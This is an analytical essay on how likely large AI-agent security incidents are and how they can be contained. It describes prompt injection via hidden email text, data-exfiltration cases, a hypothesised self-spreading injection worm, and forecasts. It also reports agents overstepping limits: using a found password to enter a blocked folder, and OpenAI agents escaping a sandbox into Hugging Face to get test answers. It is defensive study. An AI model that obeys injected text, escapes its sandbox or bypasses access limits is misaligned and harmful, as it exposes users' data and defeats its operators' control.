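# Large-scale security incidents involving deployed AI agents: how likely they are and how they can be contained

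## What AI agents are and what counts as a large-scale security incident

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act towards a goal, for example by sending email, running code or changing records. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to decide what to do with its answers, an agent carries out the steps itself, using accounts and permissions that its user or the user's employer has given it. Since 2025, technology companies have sold agents for office work, programming and customer support, and many of these agents now read private email and have working credentials.

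Because an agent can take actions, misreading a document may lead it to pay the wrong supplier or delete the wrong folder, whereas a chatbot would only give somebody a wrong summary. An outsider who can influence what the agent reads may be able to choose which supplier it pays or which folder it deletes. Security professionals disagree about whether such failures could add up to a disaster on the scale of the worst cyberattacks, and about how well the computing systems around an agent can contain them.

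### One assistant, one task

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a purchasing manager asks an AI office assistant to find a packaging supplier's new price list, copy the prices into a shared spreadsheet, and write back to the supplier to accept them.

The assistant starts with a block of text that contains instructions followed by the manager's request. The assistant's maker, and perhaps the firm's own IT department, wrote the instructions in advance to specify what the assistant is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. Software passes the whole text to the model, which predicts what text should come next. Here, the likely continuation is a short structured line requesting a mail search. The model cannot run the search itself, so the ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, detects the line, runs the search and adds the results to the end of the text. The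 model then runs again on the longer text and outputs a request to open the supplier's message. In later rounds it outputs requests to write to the spreadsheet and then to send a reply. The loop stops when the model produces a plain answer for the manager instead of another tool request.

The scaffolding also needs credentials (passwords, or access tokens that stand in for them) to get into the mail server and the spreadsheet. When the mail server receives a valid token from the manager's account, it cannot check whether the manager wanted that particular message sent. The assistant may also have memory, meaning notes it keeps from one task to the next, such as a note that this supplier quotes in euros. Long tasks create a second kind of memory, because the text eventually outgrows what the model can take in and the agent replaces the older part with its own summary.

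These parts often come from different developers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a three-day workshop of thirty experts, lists what a single deployed agent may combine: a base model, a framework that runs the loop, plug-ins, a document search system, user-specific memory, and other agents to which it delegates. Several companies or volunteers may maintain these parts, so when something goes wrong, the firm using the agent may not hold the logs that explain why.

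An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or destroy with its access if it were compromised. The purchasing assistant's blast radius is the manager's whole mailbox and every shared file the manager can edit, although the task needed only one message and one spreadsheet.

### Why the model does not keep instructions and material apart

Now suppose the supplier's message also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any assistant to forward the manager's recent contracts to an outside address. The manager doesn't see the instruction, but the scaffolding pastes it into the model's input along with the prices, and the model's next prediction may well be a request to forward the contracts.

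This is prompt injection, where an agent reads something such as a web page, an email or a file and wrongly treats text in it as an instruction. The name comes by analogy from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing a visitor types can count as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the analogy is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. David C writes that inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or piece of a word). The manager's request and the supplier's email arrive as one sequence, and the model has no separate channel for either.

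Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these labels different weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models represent the labels internally. The researchers put different labels on identical passages of web text and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same, the classifiers could learn only from the trace left by the label. The researchers then gave the models text that was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers' score for user text was 79% to 88%, when it would have been close to zero if the label had determined the result. The style of the text therefore had more influence than its label. This confusion also affects behaviour.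 Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

So the labels influence the model but don't reliably block hostile text. This weakness may not be permanent. David C says only that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and Ye and colleagues leave open the possibility that future models will track the true source of a text. But anyone who deploys an agent today has to assume that some hostile text will get through.

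Willison, the programmer and writer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that people now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its maker's rules. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the maker, but the victim of a prompt injection is the user. A company that thinks prompt injection only makes chatbots say embarrassing things will wrongly conclude that it is someone else's problem.

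### The confused deputy

Security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

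Hardy argued that the compiler failed, although no line of its code was wrong, because it held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given action. He proposed tying permission to the request. A user who wants output in a certain file must give the compiler a specific right to write to that file, and a user without that right cannot pass it on.

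An AI office assistant is a deputy in the same position. It acts with the manager's authority while it takes in text from suppliers, strangers and the open web. David C argues that Hardy's compiler could be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", so effort should shift from preventing the confusion to limiting what a confused agent can do. To judge how bad things could get (the blast radius), he proposes assuming that the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can call.

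Attackers can exploit this confusion without hidden text. In June 2026 Willison passed on reports that hackers had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to them. The chatbot was authorized to complete account recoveries and did so for whoever asked.

### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting the agents most exposed to theft. It names three capabilities:

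- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- some way of sending information out

An attacker can use an agent with all three capabilities to steal data. The purchasing assistant has all three through its mail account alone, since anyone can write to the manager, the mailbox contains private material, and the assistant can send messages. The third capability, sending data out, is harder to remove than it looks, because loading a web image or following a link also sends a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry data. By June 2025, Willison had listed seventeen products in which researchers had reported the flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. In a later case, from January 2026, a single hostile email caused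 the assistant in the mail program Superhuman to pass on the contents of dozens of other messages when it was asked to summarise recent mail. Some of those messages were financial, legal or medical.

Removing any one capability breaks the chain. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outbound requests but does not filter hostile instructions out of the model's input.

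Willison's rule covers only data theft. An agent that can edit records but cannot send data out is safe by his test, yet it could still wipe a customer database after reading a document that contains hostile instructions. Two conditions are enough for this kind of damage: the agent reads hostile text, and it can change something that matters.

### Three routes to an incident

An outsider can hijack an agent, meaning get it to act for them, through prompt injection or by stealing the login of the account that runs it. Stealing the login doesn't require tricking the agent with language. Both methods involve someone who intends the harm.

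An agent can also exceed its limits with no outsider involved. Suppose the firm has blocked the purchasing assistant from the finance folder, but the assistant can't find the old prices anywhere else. It comes across an employee's password in a shared document and uses it to get into the folder, which nobody told it to do, in order to complete the task it was given.

An agent can also cause damage by mistake. It might paste the new prices over the wrong column in a file it was authorized to edit, save the file, and destroy a year of order history. Willison, writing in August 2026, treats accidental damage (deleted files, a cleared production database) and prompt injection as two separate safety problems, and worries more about prompt injection. That ranking seems right for theft but is less obvious for destruction, since an agent can destroy data during routine work without any attacker being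 involved.

The three routes call for different defences, although limiting an agent's access helps with all of them. Filtering hostile text doesn't prevent an agent's blunders, for example, and even a good backup is no help against a leak.

Attackers also use agents. When an attacker's agent breaks into a company through an unpatched server, for example, the event is a conventional cyberattack carried out faster, and it has little bearing on whether the company's own agents are safe. The speed still matters for containment, because an intruder who can exploit a hijacked agent in minutes rather than days leaves defenders only minutes to cancel that agent's credentials.

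### The official definitions

The closest thing to an official vocabulary is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The agencies write "SI agents", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI agents". Despite the name, the definition covers any system with at least one generative model and scaffolding that gives it tools and lets it act autonomously towards a specified goal, so it includes the purchasing assistant. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, meaning those who put agents to ordinary use.

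They quote the existing US legal definition of a *cybersecurity incident*. It covers any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable use policies.

A *control incident* is a new type of incident in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task's scope or maintain human oversight. The policies may be explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

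Because of the reference to adversarial sources, an agent that obeys a prompt injection counts as acting on instructions, even though they come from an attacker. The agencies therefore do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. If the purchasing assistant forwards contracts because of hidden text in an email, the firm has suffered a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If it uses a colleague's password on its own initiative, that is a control incident, and very likely a cybersecurity incident as well. According to the agencies, an agent is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents, such as an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised movement of a machine, do not involve computer security.

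Accidents fit this definition poorly. An assistant that ruins a spreadsheet it was allowed to edit has not obviously acted "without lawful authority", and it has breached an operator's policy only if "implicit" is read broadly enough to cover a rule against causing damage. A firm that counted only control incidents would miss every hijacking and perhaps most accidents.

Some cases are even harder to classify under this wording. In September 2026 Willison highlighted one that OpenAI had reported from training, in which a model summarising its own work added a paragraph telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and answered to no company or government. No operator or attacker had written the paragraph, so anything the model did because of it would have been uninstructed. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour, so this was not a control incident. Whether it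 was a near-miss depends on how risky one considers the paragraph.

### How large is large-scale?

None of these definitions depends on size. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, and a single misdirected email could meet the legal definition of an incident. Two events from before agents were widespread illustrate what a very large incident looks like.

The first is NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017. The attackers planted it in updates to a tax program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) cites a White House assessment of $10 billion in damage and reports that the attack paralysed hundreds of firms. At the shipping company Maersk, 17 of 76 ports stopped working. Staff rebuilt 4,000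 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

Loss figures of this kind are imprecise. Steinberg and colleagues put the drug company Merck's losses at $870 million, while Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, give $670 million for 2017. A tally of victims would also leave out their customers' losses. Crosignani and colleagues found that eight listed companies together reported about $1.8 billion in direct losses, and conservatively estimated that these companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, four times as much, because goods and services did not arrive.

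The second event, in July 2024, had no attacker. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to a program that runs deep inside Windows, crashing 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's count (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024). That was under 1% of Windows machines, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurer Parametrix (2024) estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of that. The outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list (Axios, *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage*, 2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but technicians still had to repair many computers by hand, and Delta Air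 Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights before its operations returned to normal six days later.

With these two as measures, an incident is large-scale if it passes any one of three marks:

- **Loss:** about $1 billion or more. This lies just above the worst loss that either source gives for a single company in NotPetya, so one firm's very bad year would not normally qualify.
- **Victims:** a hundred or more organisations that suffer real disruption or lose data through the same cause. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both cleared this easily.
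- **Service:** an essential service, such as ports, flights, hospital care or payments, stops for more than a day across a region or a country.

The exact numbers are a convention, and one could defend half or double. The second threshold exists partly because the damage from theft is hard to price. If an agent leaked the mail of three hundred law firms, nobody would know the cost for years, and it would be strange to call the event small until then. An event that meets any of the three thresholds counts as an agent incident only if, without a deployed agent, the harm would not have happened or would have been far smaller. The Superhuman flaw was serious for anyone whose mail it exposed, but on the facts Willison gives, it falls far below these thresholds.

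### How widely agents are in use

The second mark depends on how many organisations run agents, and above all on how many run the same one. The available figures are poor. OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that connects to its owner's messaging apps, had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in early 2026, when it was two months old. But stars are bookmarks, not a reliable measure of installations. Most of the other evidence is product decisions, which Willison has followed through the year. In January, Anthropic opened Cowork, an agent for general office work, to subscribers paying $100 or more a month and, within the same week, to those paying $20. In May, Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work followed on July 9.

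The most telling of these decisions came on August 14, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its programming agent. In that mode a second model, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. These decisions show that large suppliers offer ordinary subscribers agents with access to mail and files, and that one of these suppliers now lets its agent work by default without a person approving each step. But they don't establish how many agents companies use or what those agents can access.

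## The case that a major failure is likely

People who expect a major failure worry more about how companies come to trust agents than about any particular product. A company gives an agent a little more freedom, and when nothing bad happens, the company takes that as a reason to give the agent more. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argues that this habit is setting companies up for a disaster. Willison agrees and has tried several times to predict when it will happen.

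### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people in an organisation come to accept departures from correct practice as normal. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 when a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Many people already knew that the O-rings were unreliable, but each successful launch made the institution more confident in what it was doing, as Willison said in *An AI state of the union*, an April 2026 podcast interview from Lenny's Newsletter.

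In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger makes the same diagnosis of companies that sell and deploy agents. He argues that language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can write part of the input, yet companies let their output trigger actions that matter. Because this usually goes well, companies lower their guard or skip human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's statement that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

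In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) admits that he too runs coding agents "practically as root", meaning with full control of the computer. Each time nothing goes wrong, he thinks, "oh, it's fine".

For a single user, the statistics support Rehberger. Someone who has run an agent 1,000 times without harm can be 95% confident only that the chance of harm per run is below about 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 runs would still all be harmless about one time in twenty. If a hundred thousand people each ran the agent once a day at that rate, about 300 runs a day would cause harm.

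The whole industry's record covers vastly more runs than any one user's, so it is much stronger evidence that major failures are rare. Rehberger's argument holds only if future runs differ from past ones. They probably will, since suppliers keep connecting agents to more mail and files, which gives attackers more to gain. Similarly, the space shuttle Challenger launched on a colder morning than any shuttle before it, and the cold stiffened its seals, so the earlier successful launches were a poor guide to whether that one would be safe.

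The comparison is weaker in two other respects. An O-ring can fail without anyone wanting it to, whereas a prompt injection needs an attacker who thinks it is worth the effort. People can also learn from small failures. The makers quickly fixed the data-theft flaws on Willison's 2025 list, which suggests the industry is not complacent, though the fixes left the models as easy to mislead as before.

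A critic could see Anthropic's August decision to make auto mode the default as part of the gradual loosening of safeguards that Rehberger describes. In auto mode, a second model checks each action, so whether the change weakens safeguards depends on how well that model does compared with a tired person clicking "approve".

### What the disaster might look like

In August 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler published the most detailed scenario, *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, which describes a prompt injection that spreads by itself, as a computer worm does. In his scenario, attackers wait until most people have an agent reading their mail, then send messages that hijack the agents. Each hijacked agent gives up its owner's data and forwards the message to the owner's contacts. Researchers have already shown in experiments that prompt injections can replicate themselves.

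Miessler expects the conditions for this to be met in late 2026 or early 2027. By then, he thinks, AI will very probably be reading most people's email and texts, and models that anyone can download will have caught up with GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. Attackers can use downloaded models without a supplier's restrictions. He thinks the outcome depends on whether defences against prompt injection can keep up with these models as they become more intelligent, and he is pessimistic that they will.

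The attack could send terabytes of stolen material to the attackers or the public at once. Victims would notice within hours and start changing their passwords, but the attack could easily disrupt a hundred organisations and so count as large-scale. Alternatively, the attackers could use a smaller set of stolen passwords without drawing attention, and months may pass before anyone finds out. This might do more harm to each victim, but nobody could count the victims for a long time.

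Miessler's scenario would be difficult for attackers to carry out. They need hostile text that works on models from several leading laboratories and on open models. They also have to hold it back until agents become common, and meanwhile a supplier might fix the weakness or another group might use it first. A less ambitious attacker would steal from a few rich targets now.

Former US officials have given looser warnings. For Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026), published in February, reporters questioned seven former senior officials and security experts. Most of them talked about attackers who use AI to break into hospitals or power companies, which has little to do with whether a company's own agents are safe. Two of the answers do concern agents that go wrong:

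- **Paul Nakasone**, who led the NSA and the US military's Cyber Command, imagined a group without a government behind it that loses control of its own agents, "and suddenly there is an attack on our critical infrastructure". He thought that a poorly protected sector such as water or food would be the likely victim.
- **Jen Easterly**, who led the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, expects attackers to manipulate the information that autonomous systems act on, so that a system working exactly as its designers intended takes harmful actions.

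Easterly's version is close to prompt injection, but she predicts a "quiet evolution of familiar tactics" rather than anything dramatic. She says that AI mostly enlarges old weaknesses, including automation that people trust too much. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, doubted that the big attack would be widespread, because it makes no sense to use one's best weapons on everyone. This counts against scenarios like Miessler's, at least where the attacker is a government with a particular enemy. But a criminal who wants as many passwords as possible has reason to attack widely, and NotPetya showed that even an attack on one country can spread beyond it.

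Several of the predictions that readers sent to Axios fit the pessimistic case. Manoj Nair of the security company Snyk expected the first serious attack to involve a trusted agent that a company had rushed into use without safeguards. Many of these readers work for firms that sell protection against such attacks, so their agreement is weak evidence.

### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument. Put together, their claims come to this:

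1. Deployed agents hold access that is valuable to a thief or dangerous to misuse.
2. Outsiders can mislead agents, or agents can overstep their limits unprompted.
3. Sooner or later somebody will exploit this, or chance will produce the same result.
4. One failure can reach far, or can repeat across many deployments.
5. Safeguards lag behind adoption.

If all five hold, a large-scale incident is only a matter of time.

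The first premise is hardly in dispute. As Willison notes, access to private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools.

For the second, Willison's best argument is about filters for hostile text. Some suppliers report that their defences stop a large share of attacks, and he grants that a filter might stop 97%. He calls that "a failing grade", since three attacks in a hundred would still get everything. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% after 23 attempts and 95% after 100. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one message will probably block others like it, which favours the defender, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this calculation predicts. Even a perfect test score would not have satisfied Willison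 in April, when he told Lenny's Newsletter that he wanted a proof and could not imagine what one would look like.

The pessimists have the least evidence for the third premise. Willison himself acknowledges that by April 2026 no attacker had made headlines with, say, a million-dollar theft through prompt injection, although the weakness had been public since 2022. Attackers may have had easier ways to steal, or agents may not have had access to enough worth stealing until recently. Willison adds an explanation that fits the pessimists' case less well. He thought OpenClaw had not caused a complete disaster partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus usually detected unsafe instructions.

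Rehberger and Willison say little about the fourth premise. Their argument explains why companies take growing risks, but many careless companies could have separate accidents without any of them being large. Miessler describes one way a failure could spread. The CrowdStrike outage shows another: many customers depend on one supplier, and its mistake reaches all of them within the same hour. Neither shows that agents in particular will fail together, since mail programs and company settings differ even when the model is the same.

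OpenClaw is the pessimists' favourite example for the fifth. Willison told Lenny's Newsletter that hundreds of thousands of people had set it up despite an awkward process and "catastrophic" security, and that some had lost Bitcoin wallets. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had held back from building such an assistant because they did not know how to make it secure. Within months Google and OpenAI were both selling agents for mail and office files. The launches alone do not show whether the companies had found safeguards they considered good enough or competition had changed their minds.

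### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion requires all of the first four premises. An agent without valuable access can do little damage, and a weakness does none unless someone exploits it or an accident triggers it. Without the fourth premise, the argument would predict many incidents but not a large one. A large incident does not have to spread between organisations, because an agent with enough authority at a single bank or exchange could lose $1 billion on its own.

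The conclusion does not depend on the fifth premise, that safeguards lag behind adoption. It follows as long as agents remain easy to mislead and their failures still have wide effects. But the lag is a reason to expect those conditions to last, and it makes the argument urgent. Willison and Miessler both suspect that companies will tighten security only after a serious and very public incident, which would be too late to prevent that incident.

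The argument is hard to refute because its second and third premises each offer two alternatives. Even if developers eliminated prompt injection, agents could still overstep on their own, and chance could still trigger a failure without an attacker. But the alternatives lead to different kinds of disaster. A worm needs someone to write the message that spreads it, while an agent that deletes the wrong database usually harms only its owner.

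A chain of plausible premises can still yield a modest probability. A reader who gave each of the first four premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four hold at 41%. The premises are not fully independent, since a firm that hands out broad access is probably also slow to notice trouble, and this raises the combined probability. Still, pessimists tend to argue that each step is plausible and then conclude that the disaster is likely, which does not follow.

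### The forecasting record

Some pessimists have predicted when a major failure will happen. In August 2025 Willison (2025) shared a podcast in which he had predicted a major breach within six months. In January 2026 he repeated the prediction, this time saying that a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security would happen within a year. More optimistically, he also predicted that in 2026 developers would solve sandboxing, which he regards as a key part of the defence against prompt injection.

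| Made | Forecaster | Event | Deadline | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Willison | A major breach | Six months | No definition of "major" |
| January 2026 | Willison | A "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security | Early January 2027 | A "headline-grabbing" prompt injection attack |
| February 2026 | Michael Hayden, in Axios | An AI-enabled attack on a new scale | "Maybe one year, five years?" | No measure of scale |
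| April 2026 | Willison, in Lenny's Newsletter | A "Challenger disaster" from prompt injection | None | "Very, very, very bad" |
| August 2026 | Miessler | A self-spreading prompt injection | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Terabytes of stolen data in the loud version; no clear sign in the quiet one |

Of the forecasters in the table, only Hayden, a former CIA director, gave a probability, calling the attack "assured". His forecast also covers any use of AI by attackers, so a conventional break-in that AI made faster would fulfill it even if no deployed agent failed. Miessler says only that the first big AI hack "could" be a worm, and he is vague about when his forecast period ends. If nothing has happened by spring 2027, he could fairly say that he had only described a risk.

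Willison's forecasts are the easiest to judge because he has been open about the results. By April 2026, he said, he had made some version of the prediction every six months for three years, "and it hasn't happened". These misses, about six in all, are good evidence against the claim that disaster was always imminent. If the chance of a disaster had been 50% in each half-year, six misses in a row would have had a probability of under 2%. They are much weaker evidence against a smaller risk. If the chance had been 10%, six misses would have been slightly more likely than not, yet a constant 10% per half-year gives about a 65% chance of at least one disaster over five years.

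So Willison's failed predictions count much more against his timing than against his mechanism. They also come from a period when far fewer people let agents read their mail, and the risk in each six-month period need not stay constant. But if changing conditions can excuse any number of failed predictions, the forecast is no longer useful for judging when to worry.

A better forecast would define the event in advance. For example, people could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2027, an incident that would not have happened without a deployed agent will cost its victims at least $1 billion or disrupt a hundred organisations. They could then compare their estimates with what happened. They might still disagree about how much the agent contributed, which is hard to establish when attackers combine several methods.

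### After the incidents of July and October 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test's answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, took the incident very seriously and told readers not to dismiss it as a marketing trick, but he did not say that it fulfilled his prediction of a Challenger-style disaster.

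He was right not to, because his forecasts concerned outsiders who trick an agent, and no outsider had tricked these agents. They were also running in OpenAI's research environment with some of their usual restraints switched off, so they were not deployed agents in the ordinary sense. In August Willison (2026) went further and suggested that the agents had nothing to hold them back because the model was still in training, and developers add safe behaviour later, though he admitted he knew little about how such training works in practice. If he is correct, the incident supports the claim that agents can overstep unprompted but is weaker evidence about the finished models that companies use.

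*'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is subtitled "we are losing control of AI agents". The security researcher Thomas Ptacek was unimpressed by the model. In a remark that Willison reposted, he said that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have done the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had "sounder sandboxes". If he is right, that is bad news for ordinary companies, because it would mean that the ability to break out is already cheap and widespread, and that a company's safety depends on its sandboxes, which even a leading laboratory got wrong.

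In late October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and, according to Binance, hijacked an AI tool during the theft. The sum alone exceeds the loss threshold for a large-scale incident. Whether this is the kind of disaster pessimists warned about depends on how much the thieves needed the tool.

Willison recorded another interview on 16 November, after both events, and published it with an index on 29 November (Willison, 2026). The index has one entry for OpenAI's accidental hacking of Hugging Face, a separate one headed "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection", and none for Binance. The January forecast still had more than a month left, but Willison evidently did not count either event as fulfilling it.

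He had also changed his mind about the premise behind it. Rachitsky (2026), in *Coding is solved—now what do we do?*, the host's notes to the same interview, reports that Willison "now thinks prompt injection may be solved". Willison named the problem and had previously thought solving it was impossible. Only months earlier, in August, the specialists hosting TWiT's long-running security podcast *Security Now* (2026) had called prompt injection unsolved and possibly unsolvable.

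"May be solved" is cautious, and one expert's change of mind does not show that deployed agents now resist hostile text. But if Willison's new view is correct, neither his own scenario nor Miessler's would work, because both depend on agents obeying such text. The pessimists would then have to base their case on stolen logins, accidents and agents that exceed their limits unprompted, as OpenAI's did in July.

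## The case that incidents will stay ordinary and manageable

Supporters of the opposing view can argue, without relying on Willison's change of mind, that even if agents stay easy to mislead, companies have decades of practice in running software that attackers sometimes break into. On this view, agents will add to the number of security incidents and some will be expensive, but the causes will be familiar, known precautions will stop most of them, and few will grow very large. Much of the evidence for this comes from people who don't draw that conclusion, above all the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which spent the autumn of 2026 warning of more attacks.

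### Familiar weaknesses, found faster

On 24 November the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers had taken software that security testers use to rehearse break-ins, connected it to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to commercial ones, and used it against real targets. But "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. They worked faster than a person, searched more thoroughly, learned from each failure immediately and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. It judged that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

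One of its examples is a forgotten access key. Such a key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an attacker's software can now find it in minutes. The remedy is still to find the key first and cancel it. The security executive Ori Segal sees even the Binance theft as a series of familiar steps involving one hijacked AI tool.

### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

If AI were about to overwhelm defenders, we would expect some sign of it in the records of software flaws, because AI is very good at finding them. VulnCheck, which tracks these flaws, had counted 100,222 new CVEs (entries in the public register of flaws) for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A rival count was slightly lower, at 97,664, but that was still up from 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI. Yet the share that attackers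 exploit stayed near 1.4%, or 1,363 entries in VulnCheck's catalogue.

Because the total doubled, a steady share still means twice as many exploited flaws, so the figure is evidence against an explosion in exploitation but not against a rise. Other counts show slower growth. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a comparison by Cisco's security unit Talos, which found a 105% rise in published flaws and a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of exploited ones. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had already exploited one. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both new and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. These counts differ on how fast exploitation is growing,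 but none shows it growing faster than the number of recorded flaws.

The 1.4% figure is hard to interpret because the total has grown partly through the register letting more organisations file entries. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such statistics, does not divide one count by the other. If many of the extra entries are minor flaws that no attacker would bother with, the overall percentage could stay steady while the danger from serious flaws rises.

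So far, security flaws found with AI's help have not been especially useful to attackers. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity looked at 1,061 of them and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

### What defenders gain and what slows attackers down

Garrity thinks that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do. Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code. That will happen only if new code, much of which AI now writes, doesn't add flaws at the same pace.

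The NCSC also hopes for AI agents that find weaknesses in an organisation's own systems and agents that contain breaches as they happen, according to Futurescot. But its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Mistakes are also a bigger problem for defenders, because an agent that shuts down the wrong server causes an outage, while an attacker's agent that fails can try another company.

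Finding a flaw before attackers do doesn't help customers who are slow to install the fix. In one case from early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days after the flaw was published, and five more groups within seven days. Greig reports that the Google team thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI to study published fixes, which reveal where the flaw was, than to hunt for unknown flaws.

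Attackers also have to choose victims, sort through what they steal and turn it into money, and finding more flaws does little to speed up that work. Garrity's figures fit this explanation. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as before, although far more flaws were available. Attackers did become faster overall, since the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 over the same period.

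This limit may be temporary, because agents can supply labour. It would also hardly slow a self-spreading attack like Miessler's, in which each hijacked assistant reaches the next victims.

### Slow institutions

One argument is that incidents will stay manageable because agents can only lose what people have entrusted to them, and large organisations hand over authority slowly. A bank may want audits, contracts and insurance before it lets an agent move large sums, and in the meantime its engineers can learn from small failures.

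Supporters of this argument can borrow a premise from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The three writers expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want researchers to ask how testing could become faster instead of treating the delay as fixed.

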